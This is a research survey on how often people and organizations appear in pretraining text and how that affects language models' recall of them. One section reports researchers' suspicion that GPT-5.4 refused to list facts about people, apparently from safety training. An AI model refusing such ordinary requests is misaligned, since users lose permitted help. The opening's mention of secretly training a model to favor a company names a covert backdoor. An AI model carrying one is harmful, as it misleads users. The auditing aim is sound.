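# How pretraining frequency shapes language models' representations of rare people and organizations

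## What is an entity's representation, and how is its rarity measured?

Large language models answer questions about famous people and organizations far better than questions about obscure ones, largely because the famous ones appear much more often in their training text. An auditor may still need to find a model's representation of an obscure one, for instance to check whether someone has secretly trained the model to favor a small company or a minor politician.

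A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. Most of the facts it can recall come from pretraining, a very long first round of training on web pages, books, reference works and code. An entity is a named thing, here mostly a person, an organization or a state, and its pretraining frequency is the number of times it appears in the pretraining text. Researchers usually work with substitutes for this count because people share names, organizations go by several, and most companies keep their pretraining data private.

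### From a name to a hidden state

The prompt "Tavrel Okumsen was born in the city of" names an invented person. Before the model processes it, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed list of tens of thousands. Common words usually stay whole, but an unfamiliar name is split into fragments, perhaps Tav, rel, Ok, ums and en. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) found that the tokenizer of the Pythia models, a family of open research models, cut 87% of the names in a standard test set into two or more tokens, with a median of three. Rare names tend to break into more pieces because developers build the token list so that common text takes few tokens, as Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) explain in their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*.

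The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes it up through a stack of layers. The list for a given token at a given layer is a hidden state. Every layer adds two updates to it:

x(i, ℓ) = x(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

Here x(i, ℓ) is the hidden state of token i after layer ℓ. The term a(i, ℓ) is the update from attention, which brings in information from other tokens. The term m(i, ℓ) is the update from the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which uses only that token's state. The model's weights are the numbers that determine both updates. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed while the model answers. Hidden states exist only while the model processes a prompt. If the model has learned where Okumsen was born, that fact is stored in the weights and appears in a hidden state only when a prompt triggers its recall. An entity's representation includes both the pattern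 in the hidden states and the weights that produce it.

Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the hidden state at "Tav" can't include information from "Okumsen", which comes later. The last fragment, "en", is the first position where the hidden state can draw on the whole name. Researchers therefore usually take the hidden state at a name's last token as the entity's representation, as *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) does.

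### How a model recalls a fact

Most later work on recall starts from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, by Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023). They took two older models, GPT-2 with 48 layers and GPT-J with 28, and about 1,200 prompts that each model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by". They then blocked parts of the computation to see which ones the answer depended on, and identified three steps.

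1. *Enrichment.* In the early layers, the hidden state at the name's last token fills with attributes of the entity. To measure this, Geva and colleagues translated the state into its 50 highest-scoring vocabulary tokens and counted how many came from a set of words found in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share climbed through the layers to nearly 50%. For the football player Joe Montana, the tokens included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". The MLPs do most of this work: switching them off at the name's last token for ten early layers of GPT-2 cut the share by about 88%, while switching off attention there cut it by less than 30%.
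2. *Transfer.* Attention carries information to the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. The words for the relation ("is owned by") have their effect first, and the subject's information follows in the middle and upper layers. Blocking the path from the subject at those layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the path from the other words lowered it by 35–45%.
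3. *Extraction.* The upper layers pick out the one attribute that the prompt asks for. In 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, at least one attention update at the final position already had the answer as its top token. In the subject's own hidden state the answer ranked, on average, only about 1,000th, so attention does more here than copy the most prominent attribute.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) applied the same framework to two newer models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and traced correct answers through the same three steps. For Okumsen, the first step is likely to go wrong. If the weights hold nothing about him, the early layers have nothing to add, and attention later transfers a hidden state with little to extract.

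*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models and confirmed the role of early MLPs in the GPT and LLaMA families. But in models built on Qwen, a Chinese open-weight family, early attention layers contributed more. One way of cutting off those attention layers barely changed the result, and the effect appeared only with a harsher intervention.

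The facts are also spread across layers. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) froze a name's hidden state at one layer and fed the frozen copy to every layer above. The models still gave the right answer when the state was frozen as early as, on average, layer 4.6 of 32 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. This fits the claim that enrichment finishes early. But reaching that point usually took several layers, and the model could skip at least one of them in 78.6% of Qwen's cases and 33.1% of LLaMA's. For more than 80% of the facts, Hochman and colleagues could also force a second, deeper route to the same answer. They leave open whether models ever take that route without intervention.

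Researchers conventionally read an entity's representation from its last token alone, but that token's hidden state often doesn't encode the full name. Morand and colleagues tested whether models could write out a full name from this hidden state. The best models succeeded for up to 65% of names, or 93% when they could also copy from the original sentence. A control with arbitrary three-token sequences reached only 9%, so the last token does carry information particular to entities. Success depended more on the name's frequency in the Pile, a large open collection of pretraining text, than on its number of tokens. An auditor who reads only last tokens should therefore expect the least complete information about the rarest names.

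Geva, Choe, Hochman and their colleagues all discarded prompts that the model got wrong. This makes sense in a study of recall, but it fills the samples with facts the models had already learned. The three-step account therefore describes successful recall, and applying it to an obscure name is an extrapolation.

### Two ways to read a hidden state

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read one property from a model's hidden states. It learns a direction w and an offset b, computes w·h + b for a hidden state h, and predicts that the property is present if the result is positive. If the probe works on examples outside its training set, the property has a linear representation in the model. *Slot Machines* (2026), a study of how models keep several entities apart, trained a separate linear classifier for each combination of 32 token positions and up to eight entities mentioned so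 far, to predict that entity's trait from that token. The classifiers did well on the entity under discussion and fairly well on the one just before it, but their accuracy fell quickly for more distant entities, except for the first one in the text. Probes need labeled examples, and a probe can learn something that only correlates with the label. Cheang and colleagues argue that probes for false answers have this problem and mostly detect whether the model is recalling anything about the subject.

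Researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network, on a large set of hidden states without labels. It rewrites each state as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary. In a common form, the first half computes f = ReLU(Wh + b) from the hidden state h, where ReLU sets negative values to zero, so that most entries of f are inactive. The second half rebuilds h from f, and training penalizes both errors in the rebuilt state and activity in f. The entries, called features, often match something a person can name. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives the example of a feature for Michael Jordan, whose outgoing weights lead to features for facts about him. The paper presents this as a simplification, because real models show superposition, in which they store more features than a hidden state has dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap.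 Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, put the typical overlap between two near-random directions in N dimensions at about 1/√N. In 4,096 dimensions that is 0.016, which is tiny for one pair but adds up over very many. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to separate the overlapping features.

### The long tail

In any large body of text, a few entities get most of the mentions, and the very many entities that get only a handful each form the long tail. Mention counts roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the entity with the k-th most mentions gets f(k) = f(1)/k^α mentions. Smith and colleagues estimated α at 1.23 from the frequencies of 65,026 concepts in OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly works.

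Suppose that names follow the same curve and that the most-mentioned entity in some corpus appears a million times. The tenth then appears about 59,000 times, the hundredth 3,500 times, the thousandth 200 times and the ten-thousandth 12 times. The expected count drops below one around rank 75,000. Of all mentions down to that rank, the top hundred entities account for about three quarters, while the 74,000 entities outside the top thousand share 12%, an average of seven or eight each. These figures depend heavily on the exponent, α. With α = 1, the ten-thousandth entity would have 100 mentions instead of 12. Smith and colleagues found values from about 1 for broad fields to between 3 and 4 for niche topics.

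A smooth curve has no natural point where the tail begins, and Badhe and colleagues report that the field has no agreed definition. *TailNLG* (Draetta, Oliverio and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models put database entries into words, uses one workable rule. It counts each entity's statements in Wikidata, a free database of facts in the form "Jet Li, place of birth, Beijing". Within each category, the head is the top fifth of entities that together account for 80% of the statements, and the tail is drawn from the entities below that cutoff. London and Google are in the head, and the Turkish cartoonist Doğan Güzel is in the tail. Because the cutoff varies by category, an artist in the head can have the same number of statements as a politician in the tail.

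### Counting how rare a name is

Counting mentions in the pretraining text comes closest to the definition of pretraining frequency. The obvious method, searching for the name as a string, misses some mentions and can count unrelated text. For example, a search for "Buffalo Bills", the American football team, misses "the Bills" and "the team". Adding "Buffalo" to the search also picks up mentions of the city and the animal.

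Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) built *LMEnt*, which lets researchers look up the training steps at which a model was trained on text mentioning any given entity. They marked about 400 million mentions of more than 7 million entities in English Wikipedia, which contains 3.6 billion tokens. To identify the entities, they combined links placed by Wikipedia's editors, a program that matches names to database entries, and a second program that links expressions such as "he" or "the team" to the entities they refer to. They then trained 12 small models, of up to a billion parameters, on this text.

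The annotation made a large difference to the counts. More than 97% of the passages from Gottesman and colleagues' index still concerned the right entity as they went deeper into the results for each one. That share fell to 84% for an exact search on the standard name, and to 27% for a search that ignored capital letters and included aliases. Many studies of frequency, including Morand's, rely on string searches, so their counts for people with common names deserve some suspicion.

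*LMEnt* also compares five measures of rarity with its largest model's accuracy on questions about entities: the number of passages that mention the subject, the number that mention the answer, the number that mention both, and the Wikipedia page views of the subject and of the answer. The number of passages that mention both tracked accuracy best, so of these measures, co-occurrence is the best guide to whether a model can recall a given fact. It is still a loose guide, since a passage can mention France and Paris without stating that Paris is the capital. Co-occurrence is also counted for a pair of subject and answer, so it gives no single figure for how much a model can recall about a person or a company. An auditor looking for an entity, with no particular fact in mind, would have to decide which pairs to count.

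Not all mentions are equally useful to a model. Among facts with more than ten co-occurrences, those the model answered correctly had a somewhat higher share of passages that named both entities, rather than referring to either by a pronoun or description. The difference was largest for facts with more than a thousand co-occurrences. Counting pronouns as full mentions may therefore overstate how much a model had to learn from.

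Few researchers have an annotated corpus, so many use Wikipedia page views instead. Cheang and colleagues, for instance, sort their subjects by monthly views. Page views measure what people look up, which may differ from what they write about. The number of Wikidata statements, another substitute, reflects how thoroughly volunteers have filled in the database. Smith and colleagues used the number of works on a topic in OpenAlex, a scholarly index, for 24 topics that ranged from fewer than 50 works to millions. They point out that this number combines how often authors repeat a fact with how many different facts the topic contains. A new paper usually adds new facts and does little to reinforce old ones, so the frequency of each fact should grow more slowly than the number of papers. Citation counts would also reflect how much attention other authors give a work.

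Different measures of rarity often pick out different entities. *Think Before You Link* (Pengpun, Khanuja and Neubig, 2026) compares 15 such measures on a test set for entity linking, the task of matching a name in a text to the right database entry, here with images and in five languages. Nine of the measures come from Wikipedia, including page views, article size and number of editors, and six come from Wikidata. The rarest 5% of entities on one measure overlapped with the rarest 5% on another by 37% on average, and by only 10% for some pairs. These figures are Jaccard overlaps, the number of entities in both groups divided by the number in at least one, so two lists of 100 names share 54 names at 37% overlap and 18 at 10%. Measures from the same source agreed more (48% within Wikipedia, 38% within Wikidata) than measures from different sources (30%).

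Measures of rarity can disagree about the same entity. India's 2016 withdrawal of large banknotes had 36,000 page views and 980 editors, but only 11 Wikidata statements. The Muttahida Qaumi Movement, a Pakistani political party, has a minimal English article, but 287 other Wikidata entries link to it. The strongest earlier system lost about 37 percentage points of accuracy on the entities with the fewest page views, and about as many on those with the fewest statements. A study that uses page views alone will therefore leave out many names that models handle badly. Pengpun and colleagues did not count mentions in any model's pretraining text, so their results do not show which measure comes closest to that count.

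Duplicate text affects some measures more than others. If 300 websites reprint a company's press release, a search of the raw text finds 300 mentions of the company and 300 co-occurrences with its founder, all from the same few sentences. Page views and the number of Wikidata statements may not change at all. The *LMEnt* corpus is of little use for studying this effect, because it comes from an encyclopedia, which contains far less duplicate text than the open web.

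Measures based on Wikipedia also miss the most obscure entities. Every entity in the test set that Pengpun and colleagues used has an English Wikipedia article, so even the rarest 5% are better documented than most local firms and private individuals. An entity with no article has no page views, and often no Wikidata entry either. The remaining measure is a count of its mentions in the pretraining text, which only the developer can make for most commercial models.

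## How much does accuracy fall for little-known people and organizations?

In the best-known measurement, a large model from 2022 correctly answered about 25% of trivia questions when about ten pretraining documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, and more than 55% when 10,000 did. The stronger models of 2026 answer far more questions about obscure entities correctly, but they still do better on famous ones.

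### Counting the documents behind an answer

The measurement comes from Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), who first released *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* in November 2022. They needed models whose pretraining text was public, so they mainly used two open families, BLOOM, with 560 million to 176 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and GPT-Neo, with 125 million to 20 billion.

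Kandpal and colleagues ran an entity linker over 2.1 terabytes of pretraining text and also linked the entities in TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two standard sets of factual questions. For each question, they counted the pretraining documents that contained both the question's entity and the answer's. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. They discarded questions with no such documents, assuming the linker had made a mistake, so their curves start at one document.

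Each model was given four sample questions with answers before the test question, and its answer had to match an accepted one exactly. BLOOM-176B's accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 25% to above 55%, or about ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in relevant pretraining documents. The GPT-Neo models showed the same trend, as did both families on Natural Questions. Most TriviaQA questions concern facts with 100 to 100,000 relevant documents, while the founder of a small firm may well have fewer than ten.

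Kandpal and colleagues read one document counted as relevant for each of 300 TriviaQA questions. Only 33% of the documents contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% contained something useful, so the method's precision was about 60%. If the 33% holds at every count, a question with ten documents counted as relevant has about three that contain enough to answer it. The counts are therefore better for ranking facts by rarity than for estimating how many times a model must read a fact to learn it.

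Kandpal and colleagues also counted the documents that mention only the question's entity, or only the answer's. Both counts correlated with accuracy across the whole set, but neither did among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents. So even if a company appears often in the pretraining text, a model can still fail on facts about it that few documents contain.

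Public document counts can also partly substitute for counts from commercial pretraining data, which are secret. Across five public text collections, the rank correlations between the questions' document counts ranged from 0.87 to 0.97, where 1 means an identical order. An entity that is rare in one large collection is probably rare in others, including private ones that draw on the same web.

### Rarity or difficulty?

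Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare subjects are simply harder. They took Natural Questions items that five people had each answered with the background text in front of them, and scored one person's answer against the other four. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. Kandpal and colleagues suggest this is because questions about rare subjects tend to be simple, and the articles about them are short and easy to search.

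This makes it unlikely that confusing questions explain the models' failures. But the annotators answered by reading, while the models answered from memory, and some facts, such as a company's registration number, may be hard to memorize however often they appear.

Kandpal and colleagues addressed that objection more directly with a retraining experiment. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of web text. They then drew 100 TriviaQA questions from each band of relevant-document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), deleted all the relevant documents for those questions, and trained a second model on the rest. Both models answered the same questions, so question difficulty could not explain a difference in their scores. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but the difference was small on questions with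 few, which both models answered badly.

The deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the second model trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse in general. That is unlikely to explain a large drop in accuracy on the most common facts, so the experiment is good evidence that the documents cause the accuracy on those facts. It provides little evidence about rare facts, because accuracy on them was already too low to fall much. The experiment also compares all of a fact's documents with none of them, so the evidence for how accuracy changes between ten and 10,000 documents is still only correlational.

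### Benchmarks sorted by popularity

Two other early benchmarks sort entities by popularity instead of counting documents. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, built PopQA by turning about 14,000 Wikidata facts into questions with fixed templates. They measured each subject's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views. GPT-3, the strongest model they tested, answered 35% of the questions correctly. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, its accuracy was 19%, compared with 16% for the 20-billion-parameter GPT-Neo and 15% for the 6-billion-parameter version.

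The correlation between a subject's popularity (on a logarithmic scale) and a correct answer was about 0.4 for the best GPT-3 model and 0.1 for one of the smallest models. Even a correlation of 0.4 leaves most of the variation unexplained, and the type of question explains some of it. Several of PopQA's 16 relations, such as occupation, place of birth and parents, concern people, but none is specific to organizations. Accuracy on occupations was low overall and, in the larger models, rose clearly with popularity. Accuracy on "In what country is…?" questions was high and barely changed with popularity, because the name alone often suggests the answer. Some of the 15–19% of correct answers on unpopular subjects must therefore come from guessing.

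PopQA's unpopular subjects are also less obscure than they sound. Mallen and colleagues kept a subject only if its name appeared at least once in an 800-megabyte sample of C4, about 1/380 of the corpus. A person with five mentions in all of C4 would have had roughly a 1% chance of being included.

*Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 models on 18,171 questions about films, books, academic research and general subjects. It ranked the entities of each type by popularity and split each list into a head, torso and tail, each with a third of the total popularity. Of the 7.2 million people in its film database, 35,000 (0.5%) were in the head, 88,000 (1.2%) in the torso, and the remaining 98% in the tail. It prompted models to answer "unsure" if they didn't know.

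GPT-4 correctly answered 40.3% of head questions, 33.4% of torso questions and 19.0% of tail questions. Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, scored 16.2%, 13.2% and 6.1%. The decline varied by domain. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 59.3% in the head to 10.9% in the tail on film questions, and from an already low 15.8% to 3.9% on academic questions. Sun and colleagues report scores by domain, not by type of entity, so actors share a score with films, and scholars with journals.

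GPT-4's low accuracy in the head partly reflects how Sun and colleagues measured popularity. They ranked film people by the votes that viewers had given to the films those people were known for, so anyone who worked on a hit counts as popular. For example, GPT-4 could not give the year of death of Debbi Datz-Pyle, who was identified in the question by her work on *The Matrix*. She is in the most popular tenth of the head because of the film's fame, and much less text is likely to mention her by name. GPT-4's accuracy on people who are famous themselves was probably higher than its average for the head.

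The two models also failed in different ways. GPT-4 declined to answer 36.3% of head questions and 65.1% of tail questions, so its share of wrong answers was lower in the tail (15.9%) than in the head (23.3%). When it did answer, it was right 63% of the time in the head and 54% in the tail, so most of its drop in accuracy came from not answering. For Llama 2 70B, the share of attempted answers that were right fell from 35% in the head to 14% in the tail.

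### Where newer models stand

Recent models almost always get basic facts about well-known people right. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna recognized nearly all the public figures tested. When they recognized someone, they gave the right gender and age more than 97% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored above 98% on the most prominent entities in *ShadowBench* (2026). Frontier models also did well on that benchmark's niche tiers, with one score of 78% in entertainment. No model in the earlier benchmarks scored that high, even on famous subjects, but the questions differ, so the scores are only loosely comparable.

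The gap is larger in longer answers. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) scored the factual accuracy of longer texts that models wrote about popular and rare entities. GPT-5 scored 0.74–0.88 on popular entities and 0.50–0.63 on rare ones, depending on the domain and language of the test. The smaller Llama and Qwen models scored about twice as high on popular entities as on rare ones. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), a paper on reducing copyright risk, found a similar pattern in biographies by Llama 3.1 70B. The share of correct claims leveled off much lower for rare and very rare people than for frequently mentioned ones.

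In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) prompted models to list everything they could about an entity in short statements, instead of asking fixed questions. They then compared the list with a reference text made up of the entity's Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents. Precision is the share of the model's statements that the reference text supports, and recall is the share of the facts in the reference text that the model's list covers.

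The popularity experiment, from June 2026, used 200 entities from each of three groups, defined by number of Wikidata statements. Entities in the least popular group had fewer than 20 statements each and made up 62% of all entities. Those in the most popular group had 50 or more and made up 5%.

| Model | Score | Under 20 statements | 20–49 statements | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Recall | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
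| GPT-5.4 | Precision | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Recall | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Precision | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Recall | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Precision | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model, did better on both scores as popularity rose. Llama 4 Scout, from Meta, covered less than a tenth of the reference facts at every level of popularity. GPT-5.4 covered more of the facts about popular entities, but a smaller share of its statements about them had support.

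The prompt may explain part of GPT-5.4's pattern. According to the prompt, very popular subjects could have 50 to 100 facts or more, and less popular ones as few as 5 or 10. A model that follows this guidance will give longer lists for famous entities than for obscure ones, and long lists tend to include less certain statements. In a separate test, when the prompt suggested larger numbers of facts, GPT-5.4's recall rose from 21% to 27% and its precision fell from 66% to between 52% and 55%.

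These entities are not very obscure either. Giordano and Razniewski started from random Wikipedia articles and dropped those with under 2,000 characters or fewer than ten Wikidata statements. They also used Llama 4 Scout, one of the three models tested, to screen the candidates and judge the answers. As with other tests drawn from Wikipedia, we can infer little about entities without an article from the small differences in the table.

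Another of their experiments scored people and organizations separately, with 100 entities of each. People had the lowest combined score of ten categories for all three models. GPT-5.4's recall was 13.5% for people and 27.1% for organizations, with precision of about 69% for both. Recall was 12.6% and 21.4% for DeepSeek V3.2, and 2.2% and 4.8% for Llama 4 Scout. The samples were random within each category and not matched for popularity, so the people may simply have been more obscure than the organizations.

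Giordano and Razniewski suspect that GPT-5.4 was declining to discuss people, perhaps because of safety training. It returned an empty list for 32 of the 100 people, and for no more than 16 entities in any other category. Refusals could partly explain its results on people and would fit the unchanged precision. But the other two models also did worst on people, which suggests that obscurity is at least part of the cause.

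Models often recall something about a rare subject without recalling all of it. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested this with long-tail facts and scored each response as complete, partial or failed. The best model, Kimi K3, gave complete answers 52.4% of the time. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 50.4% of responses were complete, 47.4% were partial and 2.2% failed. Gemini would therefore score about 98% on a test that accepts any correct answer, but about 50% on one that requires all of them.

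Some models can name entities that are missing from Wikidata. In *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) prompted GPT-5.1 for facts about the engineer Vannevar Bush, then for facts about every entity in its answer, and so on for 70 days. This produced a database of 1.6 million entities. In a sample of 1,000, 36.8% had no Wikidata entry. When the researchers searched the web for entities without an entry, they could confirm that 90.5% existed.

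This shows that GPT-5.1 can name many very obscure things, but it can't be used to calculate an accuracy rate for them, since nobody can count the ones the model never mentioned. The model may also have inferred some of the names. For example, the database contains 309 separate entities called "Faculty of Law", and a model can guess that a large university has one without having read about it.

### Why accuracy can't show whether a representation is weak

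An auditor who searches a model's hidden states needs to know whether a little-known company has a distinct representation there, but can't tell from low accuracy on questions about the company. Geva and colleagues identified three steps of recall: enrichment, transfer and extraction. A failure at any step can produce the same wrong answer, but only a failure of enrichment suggests a weak representation. The model may also have the fact in its weights but be unable to produce it, and *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) identifies recall as the main bottleneck.

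The same model's accuracy also depends on how it is prompted and how much it reasons. When Sun and colleagues replaced one of the two sample questions in their prompt with one of the same type as the test question, ChatGPT's accuracy rose by 8.9 percentage points in the head and 5.9 in the tail. Its rate of wrong answers rose by similar amounts, so the change mostly made it answer more often. In Giordano and Razniewski's benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 returned nothing for 90 of 500 entities at low reasoning effort but for only 15 at high effort, and its recall rose from 17% to 31%. The low-effort results alone would therefore underestimate what the model could produce about many of these entities.

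Accuracy also depends on whether the question names the entity. In *ShadowBench*, withholding the names of niche entertainment entities reduced accuracy by 20.6% for GPT-5.4 and 16.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two models' largest drops on the benchmark. The models had information about these entities but depended on the name to recall it.

A wrong answer can also come from a better-known namesake. When asked who wrote *Choke*, a novel published in 1996, GPT-4 named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a more famous novel with that title, instead of Stuart Woods. Hu and colleagues found that about 132,000 entities in their database shared a name with at least one other, and that matching by name alone would have merged them. A wrong answer about a small company with a common name may reflect a strong representation of another company and be weak evidence of how well the model represents the small one.

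Correct answers are also unreliable evidence that a model represents a particular person. A model can guess someone's nationality from their surname, or a film worker's profession by choosing the most common one, without any representation of that individual. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognize 14–20% of the invented names, so a claim by either model to recognize someone is weak evidence that its weights hold any information about that person.

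## Why does a model learn little from a few mentions?

Each mention of a fact changes a model's weights slightly, and training on other text then undoes part of the change. If the mentions are far apart, the gain from one can disappear before the next.

At each step of pretraining, the model predicts every next token in a batch of text, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next tokens more probable. A batch for OLMo, an open model, contains about 4 million tokens. A passage about a small company might supply a few hundred of them, and thousands of later steps adjust the same weights to fit text about other things.

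### Gain and loss after each mention

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured how much a model learns from each mention of a fact and how much it then forgets. They had GPT-4 write 120 passages about invented entities, such as the fortieth government of Mars, so that no model could have already read about them. They then resumed OLMo's pretraining from versions already trained on about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, and inserted the passages into the ordinary training batches. Forty passages appeared ten times in identical wording, once every 100 steps. Another forty appeared ten times in different paraphrases, and the last forty appeared once.

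At each step, Chang and colleagues measured the log probability that the model gave to the correct ending of test sentences about the passages. Some test sentences repeated a passage word for word, some paraphrased it, and some required the model to combine several statements from the passage. The log probability rose within a few dozen steps of each insertion and then fell again. It rose most for the word-for-word sentences and least for those that required combining statements. The first insertion produced the largest gain, and later gains were smaller and roughly equal.

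The version of OLMo trained on 1.5 trillion tokens learned no more from a single mention than the version trained on 170 billion. Chang and colleagues suggest that longer pretraining helps mainly because more facts appear often enough for the gains from each mention to add up.

To describe the forgetting, they calculated R(t), the share of the total gain that remained t steps after the peak that followed the last insertion. It fell in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of t:

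R(t₂) ≈ R(t₁) − a · log₁₀(t₂ / t₁)

For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo at 500 billion tokens, with paraphrased passages and paraphrased test sentences, a was 0.23, so each tenfold increase in steps removed another 23 percentage points of the gain. The line reaches zero after about 87 billion tokens, or 21,000 steps. Chang and colleagues call a limit like this the learnability threshold. They hypothesize that if a fact's mentions are further apart than the threshold, a model never learns the fact, however long it trains.

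Suppose that this model trains on 2 trillion tokens, which takes about 480,000 steps, and that the mentions of three companies are evenly spaced. The first company has 1,000 mentions, one every 480 steps. When the next mention arrives, 38% of the gain from the last one remains (1 − 0.23 × log₁₀(480)), and the new gain adds to it. The second company has 100 mentions, one every 4,800 steps, and 15% of each gain remains at the next mention. The third company has ten mentions, one every 48,000 steps. Each gain disappears less than halfway to the next mention, so the tenth mention starts from the same point as the first. On these figures, a company needs at least 23 mentions for any gain to carry over.

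The number 23 is much less certain than the pattern. Chang and colleagues followed the models for only about 1,500 steps after the insertions, or 6 billion tokens, and got the figure of 87 billion by extending their line to about 14 times that length. Other tests on the same model gave limits from 72 billion to 1.1 trillion tokens. With batches one sixteenth the size, the limit for the paraphrased sentences dropped to about 2.5 billion tokens. Chang and colleagues measured probabilities and did not check when the model began to answer correctly.

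Real mentions are also unevenly spaced, because developers shuffle the training documents. If ten mentions were placed at random in 2 trillion tokens, about a third of the gaps between them would be shorter than 87 billion tokens. Some facts with ten mentions would therefore have several close together by chance, so the probability of learning a fact should fall gradually with rarity instead of dropping to zero at a fixed number of mentions.

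Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted invented biographies and other texts up to 256 times into the training text for complete pretraining runs of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. With the same number of copies, the models remembered the texts less well after a run of 500 billion tokens than after one of 100 billion. Chang's account predicts this, because the copies were five times further apart in the longer run.

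Timing mattered too. When Wei and colleagues inserted the texts only during the first quarter of a 100-billion-token run, the 1-billion-parameter model trained on the remaining 75 billion tokens without another copy and had not memorized the texts by the end. When they inserted them only during the last quarter, it memorized more than when the copies were spread over the whole run. Chang and colleagues estimated that for the smaller OLMo, 500 billion tokens into training, a gain disappears completely after another 13 to 52 billion tokens.

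### How many facts fit

Even without forgetting, the weights can hold only a limited amount of information. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this limit in bits, using biographies of invented people. One bit can record a choice between two equally likely options, so recording which of 300 universities a person attended takes log₂ 300, or 8.2 bits. The birth date takes 16.0 bits, the birth city 7.6, the major 6.6, the employer 8.0 and the pronoun 1. The city of work adds nothing because it follows from the employer. The total is about 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name.

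Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters only on these biographies. They used the probabilities each model gave to the correct names and attributes to calculate how much it had stored. When each person appeared 1,000 times, the best models stored just over 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. The best models stored about 1 bit per parameter when each person appeared 100 times.

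For a model with 7 billion parameters, this gives:

- after 1,000 exposures: 7 billion × 2 ÷ 47.6 ≈ 294 million people
- after 100 exposures: 7 billion × 1 ÷ 47.6 ≈ 147 million people

Cutting the exposures by a factor of ten therefore only halves the capacity. But both figures are extrapolated from models at most one fourteenth the size, and Allen-Zhu and Li did not run the same test with ten exposures, which would be closer to an obscure person's situation.

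No model trained on real text will learn the biographies of anywhere near 294 million people. A biography takes about 80 tokens, so 1,000 exposures for each person would require more than 20 trillion tokens of biographies alone. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens of all kinds of text. A general-purpose model also uses its weights for grammar, code and everything else in its training text.

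The invented people also all appeared equally often, while real people are mentioned at very uneven rates. Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) found in *Cram Less to Fit More* that when the training text contains more facts than a model can hold, the model learns fewer than it could hold. The shortfall grows when a few facts appear very often and most appear seldom. Their remedy is to leave some facts out of the training text.

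Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on sequences of randomly chosen tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, and calculated how much further those sequences could be compressed with a trained model than without it. The result is a limit on raw storage. A model can store a random sequence without being able to answer a question about it, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li checked that their models could answer questions about most of what they had stored. Dividing 3.6 bits by 47.6 would therefore overstate how many people a model can learn about. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of closed models from the facts they can recall, treats the two results as ends of a single range.

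### Competition from other text

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested what happens when useful biographies make up only an eighth of the training text. The rest was biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared at most once. With 100 exposures to each useful biography, this filler reduced the model's capacity for useful facts by a factor of up to 20. Even with 1,000 exposures, capacity was 1.3 times lower than with 100 exposures and no filler.

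The filler, which Allen-Zhu and Li call junk, looks a lot like the long tail, with a huge number of names and almost no repetition. When the filler repeated facts about the same 1,000 people, it did no harm. Starting each useful biography with a special marker also reduced the harm from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Allen-Zhu and Li infer that putting a website's address before each page of real training text would help models favor reliable sites, but they tested this only on invented biographies.

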